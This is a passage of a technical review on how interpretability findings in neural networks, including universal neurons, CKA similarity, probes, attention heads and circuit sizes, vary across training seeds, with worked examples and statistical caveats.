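One such task is turning English statements into questions. The correct question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is formed by moving "does", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. A network that had learned to move the first auxiliary would begin the question with "doesn't". If both rules give the same answer for every training sentence, the network could learn either. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) had already reported that reruns of one recurrent network got the first word right in anywhere from 17% to 90% of unfamiliar sentences.

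Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers from 50 seeds on each of several data mixtures. Every network scored 100% on the ordinary test. On sentences that distinguish the rules, every run whose accuracy had settled during training ended at either 0% or 100%. In the other runs, accuracy kept switching and often ended in between, so the two clusters are clear only after removing these unstable runs.

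The training data strongly affect how much the seed matters. When the data had no examples in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, none of the 50 networks learned the correct rule. Networks trained on fewer than five sentence structures memorized them. With five to 20 structures, training was unstable and the outcome depended on the seed. With 50 or more, networks reliably settled on a rule. A developer may therefore be able to reduce sensitivity to the seed by changing the data.

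Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, looked for internal signs of the rule a network has learned. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses, with 15 runs for each of 18 settings. In training, every string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. Strings such as "())(" distinguish the two rules because they have equal numbers of each parenthesis but are not properly nested. The networks formed three clusters, one that counted, one that checked nesting and a small one that judged by the first symbol alone. None of the one-layer networks learned the nesting rule. Deeper networks learned either rule, depending on the settings and the seed.

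Some attention heads separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones from all other positions. Networks with such a head on ordinary strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the rule by forcing all the heads to spread their attention evenly. Networks whose heads consistently focused on the positions with too many closing parentheses became worse at nesting. Networks with a much more common type of head, whose focus depends on how the string ends, became better, which showed that these heads interfered with the nesting rule even though their presence reliably predicted it.

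Similarly, in 79 networks trained to form questions, an attention pattern predicted which rule a network would follow, but removing the pattern left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. Studying many reruns can reveal that an internal pattern accompanies a behaviour, which is impossible with one network, but finding out whether the pattern causes the behaviour still takes an intervention.

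### Why the average can mislead

Zhao and colleagues found that results across seeds form clusters near the model size at which an ability first appears. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models always failed. Once models had at least three layers, or in a separate experiment at least two heads per layer, some seeds succeeded while others still failed. The share of seeds that succeeded then grew gradually with model size.

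To see how this affects summary statistics, suppose that in a similar case every failed run scores 5% and every successful run scores 95%.

| Model size | Successful runs | Mean score | Standard deviation | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 23% | 36 | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 41% | 44 | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 59% | 44 | 95% |
| Largest | 80% | 77% | 36 | 95% |

No model scores near 41% or 59%. For the large model, one standard deviation above the mean is 103%, which is impossible. The mean also obscures why performance improves, since a successful large model is no better than a successful small one. Someone who trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump at a size that depends on luck.

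If 60% of runs succeed on average, three runs have a 28% chance of all succeeding or all failing, and the standard deviation will then appear to be zero. When outcomes form two clusters, it is more informative to report the share of runs in each cluster and the typical score within it. The same applies to internal measurements, such as how much a particular attention head contributes to an answer.

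All-or-nothing scoring can create artificial clusters, because an answer with one wrong digit counts the same as a completely wrong one. Zhao and colleagues checked for this with a continuous measure of error, and the clusters remained.

### How far the results carry over to language models

In most of these experiments, networks trained from different seeds learn the same general form of solution, such as adding with waves or combining representations of a group, and the seed mostly affects which variant they learn. The grammar and parentheses tasks are an important exception, because the seed can affect which rule the network learns. The training data for those tasks fit more than one rule, as is surely true for much of what language models learn.

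Zhao and colleagues moved towards larger models by using the Qwen2.5 family of language models. They randomized the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer 80 times, then trained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, the copies of the half-billion-parameter model formed two clusters, one that got almost no answers right and one that scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20% questions, or with a model three times as large, all the copies scored about as well as guessing or better.

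That experiment suggests that clusters also occur outside toy tasks, but the ability involved was mainly answering in the right format. The copies also shared nearly all their pretrained weights, so the experiment can't show how much full pretraining runs would differ. The copies' training losses formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer who monitored only the loss would have missed the split.

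The algorithms found in small networks may not carry over to large language models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The model answers questions such as which month comes six months after August with the same base-10 addition mechanism that it uses for ordinary sums. Researchers had expected it to use its separate representations of months, weekdays and hours. A network trained only on modular addition has no ordinary addition mechanism to reuse, so it faces a different problem even when the question looks the same.

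For small tasks, researchers can also use mathematical theory to work out which solutions are possible. The calculation by Jeong and colleagues, for instance, is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure. Nobody has a list of possible solutions for most language tasks, which makes it much harder to tell whether two networks use variants of one solution or two different solutions. According to *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), circuit studies still typically examine a single model, so they couldn't detect clusters even if clusters were common.

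## Representations, neurons and probes across seeds

Where no list of possible solutions exists, researchers compare the internals of retrained networks directly. They look for the same unit in both networks, compare whole layers, or train a probe on each network. The results often conflict because each method ignores different kinds of variation, and two seeds tend to look more alike under methods that ignore more. Matching units ignores only their order. Because each network gets its own probe, probing also ignores any invertible linear mixing of the units.

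### Matching units and comparing layers

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked in *Convergent Learning* whether separately trained image classifiers learn the same units. They ran the networks on the same images and paired each unit with the unit in another network whose activations correlated best with its own. Some units had a close counterpart in every network and others had none. Even so, groups of units in different networks often carried the same information.

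For example, suppose one network has units that compute $x$ and $y$, and another has units that compute $x+y$ and $x-y$. If $x$ and $y$ are independent and vary equally, no unit in one network has an absolute correlation above 0.71 with any unit in the other, although either pair can be calculated exactly from the other. This may explain why later studies reached opposite conclusions. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that found "very low similarity" between networks with different starting weights, and another that joined different networks with a linear map and lost little performance.

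Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers without matching units. For each pair of inputs $i$ and $j$, take the inner product of the layer's two activation vectors, which gives a table $K$ for each network. Then subtract the row and column averages to get $\bar K$. The linear version of CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar K^A_{ij}\,\bar K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\bar K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\bar K^B_{ij})^2}}$$

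CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Reordering or rotating the units leaves every inner product unchanged, so the small network with its two units swapped has a CKA of 1 with the original.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), who brought CKA to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, tested the measure on networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used it to find the most similar layer of another. A good measure should match layers at the same depth. CKA almost always did so for a small image classifier, while older measures based on canonical correlation mostly failed. This result shows that layer 5 of one network resembles layer 5 of the other more than it resembles layer 4, but not how close the resemblance is.

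A raw CKA score is hard to interpret because its chance level varies. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average score after randomly re-pairing the inputs:

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A r_B}}{m-1}$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the effective number of directions in which a layer's activations vary. With 1,001 inputs, two layers with 20 effective directions each would have a CKA of 0.02 by chance, and two layers with 300 each would have a CKA of 0.30. A CKA of 0.35 is therefore far above chance in the first case and barely above it in the second.

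CKA can also be below 1 for networks that compute exactly the same function. Suppose a layer holds two values, and on four inputs they are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A second network triples the first value and divides the weights applied to it by three. The networks' outputs are identical, but the CKA between the two layers is 0.78.

Shi and colleagues proved that something similar happens in a simple linear network trained to reproduce its input. Under an idealized form of gradient descent, two runs from independent starting weights almost surely have a CKA below 1, however much data they see. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes this difference. They also found that two runs of an image network trained without weight decay differed more in the distances between their internal representations of inputs than in their outputs. Weight decay removed this excess. However,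 several of their other predictions failed for real networks.

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether networks that a similarity measure rates as different also behave differently. They measured behaviour by probe accuracy and by accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data, and their comparisons included language models trained from different seeds. Each popular measure had weaknesses, but an older one, orthogonal Procrustes, did surprisingly well. It rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. In some settings, no measure tracked the differences in behaviour, so a high similarity score can't replace a behavioural test.

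A weaker check is to compare the layers within each network and see whether the same pattern recurs across seeds. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports very similar patterns of CKA between layers across three seeds. But the models were trained on formal derivations before language, which may have made the runs more alike than runs without that earlier training.

Showing that similarity is reliable also takes many runs. Shi and colleagues count only pairs with no network in common, and calculate that their criterion for reliable agreement requires at least 29 such pairs, or 58 networks, even if every pair agrees.

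### Universal neurons

Gurnee and colleagues also studied individual units, this time in language models. They used five GPT-2 small and five GPT-2 medium models from the Stanford project that also trained the five sibling models used in the repeated-name task.

1. Run all five models on the same 100 million tokens of text and record every neuron's activations.
2. For each neuron in model *a*, find the neuron in model *b*, in any layer, whose activations correlate best with it.
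3. Mix the neurons in each layer of model *b* with random weights, which approximates a rotation, and find the best match among the mixtures.
4. Subtract the second correlation from the first, repeat for models *c*, *d* and *e*, and average the four differences.

In symbols, the excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m \in \{b,c,d,e\}}\Big(\max_j \rho^{a,m}_{i,j} - \max_j \bar\rho^{a,m}_{i,j}\Big)$$

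where $\rho$ is a correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ is a correlation with a mixture. The mixtures supply the baseline that any search for a best match needs. They keep nearly all of a layer's information but scramble the individual neurons. A high excess therefore means that training favours this particular neuron, not just a layer that contains the same information somewhere.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M. A neuron with a close match in one model trained from another seed usually had one in all of them. Among the universal neurons of GPT-2 medium, the best and worst of the four matches differed by only 0.1 on average. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

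The criterion is strict. A neuron whose best matches have an average correlation of 0.8 fails if the mixtures reach 0.4, even though 0.8 would normally count as a good match. So the other 95% to 99% of neurons aren't necessarily unique to one seed.

Universal neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that respond to one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand, wrote several hundred automated tests, and sorted them into families. The table shows where these families occur in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers numbered from zero.

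| Family | When the neurons are active | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | The current token is a particular word or part of a word | Mostly layers 0–1 |
| Previous token | The token before has some property, such as containing a comma | Mostly layers 4–6 |
| Position | The token is at certain positions in the text | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | The token is a negation, a plural or a certain verb form | No particular depth |
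| Context | The text has a certain topic or language, such as medicine or places in Canada | Not specified |

Some unigram neurons respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Universal neurons of this kind exist for 18 of the 26 letters. Many universal neurons have near-duplicates within the same model, so there are fewer distinct functions than neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues then examined how neurons affect the output. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons lower it. In all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons become more common after the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. Because the pattern appears in all five models, it is a finding about the training recipe and not just one seed. The evidence for "entropy neurons",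 which change the model's confidence without much changing its ranking of the next tokens, comes from interventions on only one medium model and one small one.

It is unclear why GPT-2 small has a larger share of universal neurons than GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universality may decline as models grow. Shi and colleagues point out that the baseline could be responsible. If the best correlation with random mixtures rises with model size faster than the best correlation with real neurons, the excess over the baseline shrinks even though the neurons match as well as in the smaller model. Shi and colleagues propose recalculating the shares with one fixed baseline, but they haven't measured the effect.

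Both explanations look incomplete given the results for Pythia-160M. It has as many neurons as GPT-2 small, but Gurnee and colleagues found that its best matches, baselines and excess correlations were distributed almost exactly like those of GPT-2 medium, which has more than twice as many neurons. Something other than size must therefore make GPT-2 small unusual, at least in this comparison.

Gurnee and colleagues took the low shares as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire have since defended neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges,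 Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These results don't contradict the low shares, because a neuron can have a clear function in one network and no counterpart in a network trained from another seed. Cammarata observes that in image models a single neuron for cars splits into neurons for many specific kinds of car when the network has more capacity. Networks trained from different seeds might split the concept differently, so every neuron would be easy to describe but few would match. A catalogue of one model's neurons would then be of little use for the next training run.

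### When universal neurons appear and what removing them does

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on five GPT-2 small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. The table shows the percentage of neurons that count as universal.

| Minimum excess correlation | 25% of training | 50% of training | 75% of training |
|---|---|---|---|
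| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the share almost fivefold, while the share hardly changes over the last half of the measured period. The figure of about 5% universal neurons therefore depends partly on the threshold, as Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge. Most universal neurons already exist a quarter of the way through training, but the table has no earlier measurements, so it is unclear when they first appear. More than 80% of them are still universal at the next measurement, and over 90% in the last two layers.

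Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero. This changed the models' predictions substantially, and universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. Zeroing all the other neurons changed the predictions very little.

The second result is hard to believe. Taken literally, it means that GPT-2 small would work almost normally with about 94% of its neurons switched off. The paper doesn't explain how this is possible, and other researchers should reproduce the result before anyone relies on it. Even the first result needs a better control. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons have unusually large weights, so removing them may do more damage for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of non-universal neurons with similarly large weights from the same layers.

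### Probe accuracy across seeds

Probe results are more reassuring. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on the PolyPythias runs for seven tasks: part of speech, grammatical dependencies, named entities, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), semantic tags, sentiment and topic. Each probe's input is a weighted average of all the layers, with the weights learned during probe training.

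An ordinary probe can learn to fit labels even to random activations, so they used a training objective that also penalizes complicated probes. They measured how well each probe classified tokens and how short a description it needed compared with a probe on the untrained network.

Both measures began to improve around step 1,000 and were mostly stable from step 10,000 of 143,000. The curves were similar across seeds at every model size, and van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the representations remain similar across seeds. The measurements support only the weaker claim that similar amounts of information are available to a probe.

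A third measure, the "subspace angle" between two probes, ranges from 0° for the same subspace to 90° for completely different ones. It fell to about 20° by the end of training. This angle compares probes from successive checkpoints of a single run, so it shows that the probes stabilize within each run, but not that different seeds settle on the same directions. The correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 reported for the three measures compare model sizes, not seeds.

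Stable accuracy is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because each probe adapts to its own network. Suppose the activations of network B are a reversible linear mixture of those of network A, so that $h_B = V h_A$. For any probe direction $w$ in A,

$$w \cdot h_A = \big(V^{-\top} w\big) \cdot h_B$$

A linear probe trained on network B can therefore have exactly the same accuracy as one trained on network A, even if the directions the two probes find have nothing in common. Accuracy can be just as stable across seeds when the networks share very little. For example, a word's part of speech is often clear from the word itself, so a probe can get much of the information it needs from any network that keeps track of which word it is reading.

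Networks can also differ in how they use the information. Suppose two networks must choose between "is" and "are", and both store whether the subject is plural and whether the nearest noun is plural. The two facts agree in nearly all the training sentences, but the first network bases its choice on the subject and the second on the nearest noun. A probe for the subject's number works perfectly on both, but deleting that information changes only the first network's answers. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) draws the same distinction for networks that learn the electrical behaviour of a nerve cell. Information about the cell's hidden gates can be recovered from several architectures, but this does not establish that a network has learned the equations that govern the gates.

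### Directions and causal effects

A probe's accuracy could stay the same across seeds even if its direction, its best layer or the effect of changing the activations along that direction varied. The PolyPythias accuracies don't show which layer is best, because each probe combines all the layers. Comparing the learned layer weights across seeds would test more directly whether the best layer varies.

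There is some evidence about directions. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters that differ only in seed. For each pair and layer, he found the rotation $R$ that best aligned the two models' internal states, which have $d = 512$ dimensions, and measured its distance from $I$, the rotation that changes nothing. This distance determines how much a typical direction moves. The average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is

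$$1 - \frac{\lVert R - I\rVert_F^2}{2d}$$

McCann's average distance between seeds was 31.99, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.0006, so a direction copied unchanged from one seed to another is, on average, unrelated to its counterpart. This average may overstate the difference in the directions that matter, because the fitted rotation is close to arbitrary in directions where activations barely vary. Within one run, the distance between step 3,000 and the end of training was 16.81 at one layer, a cosine of 0.72, so even a probe from an earlier checkpoint of the same run may need refitting.

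McCann also tested steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Each vector was the difference between the average activations for two sets of 20 sentences, such as positive and negative ones. When he added the same vectors without alignment to models trained from other seeds, they shifted the output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model. A vector that no longer points along the intended direction can disrupt the model, so a larger shift doesn't mean a stronger intended effect.

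Aligning the seeds by rotation removes much of the mismatch between them, but not all of it. After alignment, the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on one seed had average activation correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44 between models. McCann's claim that the seeds compute the same function up to a rotation is therefore too strong for these models.

To test whether a probe finding holds after retraining, a researcher could fit the probe on one model, use separate text to align a second model's representations with the first's, and apply the probe to the second model without refitting it. The researcher could then remove the probe's direction from both models and compare how their behaviour changes. If the probe transfers but removing the direction affects only one model, both models contain the information but only one uses it.

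McCann ran a related causal comparison on a two-layer transformer that tracks the nesting of three kinds of brackets, but he compared whole components instead of probe directions. He trained models from five seeds and made them share their input and output weights, which should make them more alike. Their outputs were nearly identical. He then removed each of ten components from one model, measured the damage, and used the results to predict the damage in the other four models after aligning them. The correlations between predicted and actual damage were only 0.52 to 0.69. With ten components these figures are imprecise (a correlation of 0.52 is compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.9), but they are far below 0.99, the standard McCann had set in advance for saying that the models had the same causal structure.

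## Attention heads and circuits across seeds

A probe shows that a network contains some information, while a circuit claim also identifies the components that use it. A retrained model might do the same task with the same kinds of heads in different layers, with more heads, or with heads that form later in training. Whether it has "the same circuit" depends on which of these differences count.

Trott proposes five ways the circuits of two models can correspond. Several are easiest to illustrate with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

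| Respect | Example of a claim that could hold across seeds |
|---|---|
| Function | Every model has a head that attends to the previous token |
| Position | That head is about halfway through the layers |
| Timing | It forms after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relations | Induction heads use the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer |
| Configuration | The weights of such heads lie in one region of weight space |

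Two circuits must at least share a function to count as the same, but Trott thinks the case is more convincing if they also match in other respects, such as position (that is, layer) or weights. Claims about weights make sense only after the models are aligned.

### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott tested timing and position with nine Pythia seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. He ran the models on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score of head $h$ is

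$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of its attention that the head directs from token $i$ to the token before it. A head that gives the previous token 90%, 70% and 80% of its attention in a four-token sentence scores 0.8.

In all 36 runs, the highest score in the model began to rise steeply around training step 1,000. A single curve that depends only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in these scores. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

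The seeds do agree in timing, but the agreement is somewhat coarse because the saved checkpoints around the onset are from steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. Two seeds could differ by hundreds of steps without any visible difference in the data. The average correlation between the curves of two seeds was 0.99 for models of the same size, but it was also 0.95 for models of different sizes, so most of that similarity isn't specific to the recipe.

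Position was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, the heads usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4 of six. Across model sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. Trott measured where the heads attend but didn't test how removing them affects the output, so his experiment doesn't establish that they have the same function in every seed.

### Word-sense heads in nine seeds

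In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that help a model work out which meaning of a word is intended, such as whether "lamb" refers to food ("marinated lamb") or an animal ("friendly lamb"). They measured how much attention each head directs from the ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning. They also tested how well the model's internal representations of the noun predict people's ratings of how closely two uses are related.

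When these measurements were repeated on the nine seeds of Pythia-14M, all nine improved at similar points in training, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the informative word was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

The layer varies less across seeds than it would by chance. If each head's layer were picked at random from the six, the chance that all nine heads would fall in the same two neighbouring layers would be about 1 in 4,000. The seed seems to determine which of two adjacent layers the head appears in, and the training recipe rules out most of the others.

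Van der Wal and colleagues explain that a new seed in these runs changes the make-up of the batches as well as the starting weights, although Rivière and Trott describe the seeds as trained on the same sequence of tokens. The starting weights may therefore not be the only cause of the choice of layer.

The two studies are also less independent than they look. They use the same nine small models, and in the word-sense sentences the informative word always comes directly before the noun, so any previous-token head will score highly. Rivière and Trott checked for this in the main release of Pythia-14M by inserting words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of their two candidate heads switched its attention to "of", while the other still attended to "friendly". They also disabled both heads in that model, which did more damage than disabling two other heads in the same layer. They ran neither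 check on the nine seeds, so that analysis may have found Trott's previous-token heads again.

### Comparing every head

Another approach is to compare all the heads without choosing a function in advance. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of 26 designs. They trained each two-, four- and eight-layer design 50 times, and each design with the 12-layer architecture of GPT-2 small five times. They recorded every head's attention pattern on 100 prompts and measured its similarity to the pattern of each head in the same layer of another run. A head's stability is its highest similarity in each of the other runs, averaged over those runs.

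Middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer design, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches in any layer, most heads still had their best match at the same depth, although the matches were more scattered in the middle layers. In deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to influence the output more than the stable ones, so the variation is not limited to unimportant heads. Training with weight decay made the heads considerably more stable. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that weight decay removes differences between runs of a simple linear network.

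The comparison needs a baseline, though, because Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers closely resemble the other heads in their own layer. If all the heads in a layer have a similarity of about 0.9 to one another, each will have a match of about 0.9 in a rerun even if training doesn't reproduce any individual head. Subtracting the similarity within each layer would show how much of the dip in the middle layers remains.

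*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that a model trained with one extra seed matched long-distance brackets about as accurately as the main model, but its specialized attention was in layer 0 instead of layer 1.

### Circuits at other checkpoints and sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared checkpoints within single Pythia runs and compared models of different sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues also describe it as a study of consistency across checkpoints and scale. The study did not vary the seed, although readers sometimes take it as evidence about seeds.

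Tigges and colleagues studied four tasks, including the repeated-name task from *Interpretability in the Wild*, whose usual name is indirect object identification. For each checkpoint, they estimated how much every connection between components matters and searched for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance. (The method adds some variation of its own, since *Certified Circuits*, a 2026 paper, cites evidence that it can return quite different circuits when rerun on the same data.)

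Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", stopped doing so late in training, just as a head six layers deeper started. The model's performance remained steady through these changes.

To test whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues divided the name circuit into three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to redirect attention, and a last group promotes the right name or suppresses the wrong one. They measured how much of the relevant effect passed through the expected heads at each step. The shares were generally above 50%, stayed stable after the circuit formed, and were also high in larger models. One difference was that the circuit in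 Pythia-160M lacked a type of repetition-detecting head that the larger models had.

The comparison across sizes provides indirect evidence about seeds, because models of different sizes can't share starting weights. If the same three steps appear at several sizes, they probably don't depend on one particular initialization. Checkpoints are weaker evidence because they all come from one run, and whatever the seed determined early in training could persist to the end.

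### Smallest sufficient sets

He and colleagues compared circuits across seeds directly. They first trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a string of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The networks have only one fact to remember, and the experiment measures how many units carry it. The method is called an interchange intervention:

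1. The network reads a base sequence, such as 100, which has an odd number of 1s.
2. In a separate run, it reads a donor sequence, such as 110, which has an even number.
3. The researchers overwrite some of the hidden units in the base run with their values from the donor run.
4. The network continues with the same ending, such as 010. If the overwritten units carry the odd-or-even fact, it answers "odd", as it would for 110010. Without the intervention, it would answer "even", as for 100010.

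He and colleagues repeated this for every combination of three-digit base, donor and ending (512 in all) and every set of units. They define the circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90% of the time:

$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}$$

where $\mu_S$ is the success rate of set $S$ and $\tau$ is the threshold. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Three units were therefore enough in 29 of 30 runs, which supports the claim that they are enough in at least 85% of runs of this recipe. A claim that the circuit has exactly three units would be wrong for more than a third of the networks.

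The threshold is easier to reach here than it sounds, because the base and the donor have the same parity in half of the combinations. Overwriting nothing would therefore succeed about 50% of the time.

For the language models, He and colleagues used the indirect object identification task and swapped the outputs of attention heads at the last token. In this setup, the base and donor prompts always have different correct answers.

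They wrote 12 sentence templates, filled them from a list of 149 names and drew 2,048 pairs of prompts. For each of the six models, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 heads with the largest individual effects. To make sure they hadn't missed a smaller circuit, they also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them.

The finding that two or three heads are enough at the 90% threshold doesn't conflict with the 26 that Wang and colleagues assigned to the circuit in GPT-2 small, because the intervention tests for a bottleneck at the last token and leaves the other heads working. Wang and colleagues had already identified the three heads in GPT-2 small as reducing later heads' attention to the repeated name. Once these three receive the donor's values, the later heads copy the other name without further intervention. The next test could be whether the siblings' pairs also reduce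 later heads' attention to the repeated name, which would establish a match in function as well as in size.

### How a threshold creates differences

At a threshold of 95%, the siblings no longer agree on two heads. At 98% they agree again, but on a different number. The middle columns below give the success rate of the best set of heads of each size.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at 90% | Size at 95% | Size at 98% |
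|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Because circuit size is a whole number of heads, a small change in success rate can change it by a full head. Seed 777's best pair succeeds on about 1,958 of the 2,048 prompt pairs, or 95.6%. With 13 more failures, its rate would drop to just under 95%, and its circuit size at that threshold would increase from two to three, even though nothing important about the model would have changed. The success rates are simpler to interpret. Across the five siblings, the best pairs succeed between 90.5% and 97.5% of the time, and the best sets of three between 99.0% and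 99.9%.

The agreement at the 90% threshold is just as fragile, because seed 343 passes by only about ten prompt pairs. He and colleagues' rates are exact for the prompts they used, but another 2,048 pairs would give slightly different rates, with a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points. If seed 343's true rate is 90.5%, it would miss the threshold in about one in five such samples. With only 100 prompts, it would miss about half the time.

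The best pair of heads in GPT-2 small succeeds only 46.6% of the time, so a small change to the threshold wouldn't make it match the siblings. At every threshold from 50% to 98%, it needs at least one more head than any of them. (Its set of four is the smallest found among the 14 candidate heads, but the researchers didn't test every set of three.) The siblings were trained on a different collection of web text and also scale their attention scores differently in each layer, which could explain the gap.

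Circuit size can also change within a single run. He and colleagues followed seed 21 from step 200,000 to step 400,000 and measured the best pair of heads at five checkpoints. The rates were 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3%, which gives circuit sizes of 2, 3, 3, 3 and 2 at the 95% threshold. The model's task accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. They searched only the final model's candidate heads, so an earlier checkpoint could have had a better pair. Even so, stopping the run at a different point changes the reported size as much as changing the seed does.

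The same problem affects circuits with many connections. Suppose a circuit with 60 connections keeps exactly 80% of a model's performance, and every ten further connections add a quarter of a percentage point. In a rerun whose scores are all half a point lower, the smallest circuit that keeps 80% has 80 connections, so a half-point difference in performance makes the circuit a third larger. Tigges and colleagues found that circuit sizes could fluctuate considerably during training while the algorithm stayed the same, and their 80% cutoff may partly explain the fluctuation.

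### The cost of being sure

A score close to the threshold also takes far more evidence to confirm. He and colleagues prove that a procedure with error rate $\alpha$ that is certain to confirm a true claim needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}}$$

interventions to show that a set with success rate $\mu$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. For a 5% error rate and a 90% threshold, the minimum is about 70 interventions for seed 81, whose best pair reaches 97.5%, and about 20,000 for seed 343. Their own procedure, which doesn't know in advance which set is best, took a median of 391 and 72,728. Near the threshold, halving the margin roughly quadruples the cost.

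The usual shortcut is to test all the candidate sets on one batch of prompts and report the smallest that passes, which favours sets that happened to do well on that batch. When He and colleagues set the threshold half a point above the true best rate, making the claim false, the shortcut still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

They then applied their procedure to seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, on three tasks. Before each test, they recorded the claim and the number of interventions they expected to need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a set of a given size or smaller is sufficient, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. For recalling a country's capital, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in one family needs exactly two heads, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models in the same family each need exactly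 three. Larger models evidently don't always need larger circuits, but this comparison doesn't show how circuits vary across seeds, because the models differ in size.

The guarantees are strong, but each covers one set of weights and can't show what a rerun would have learned.

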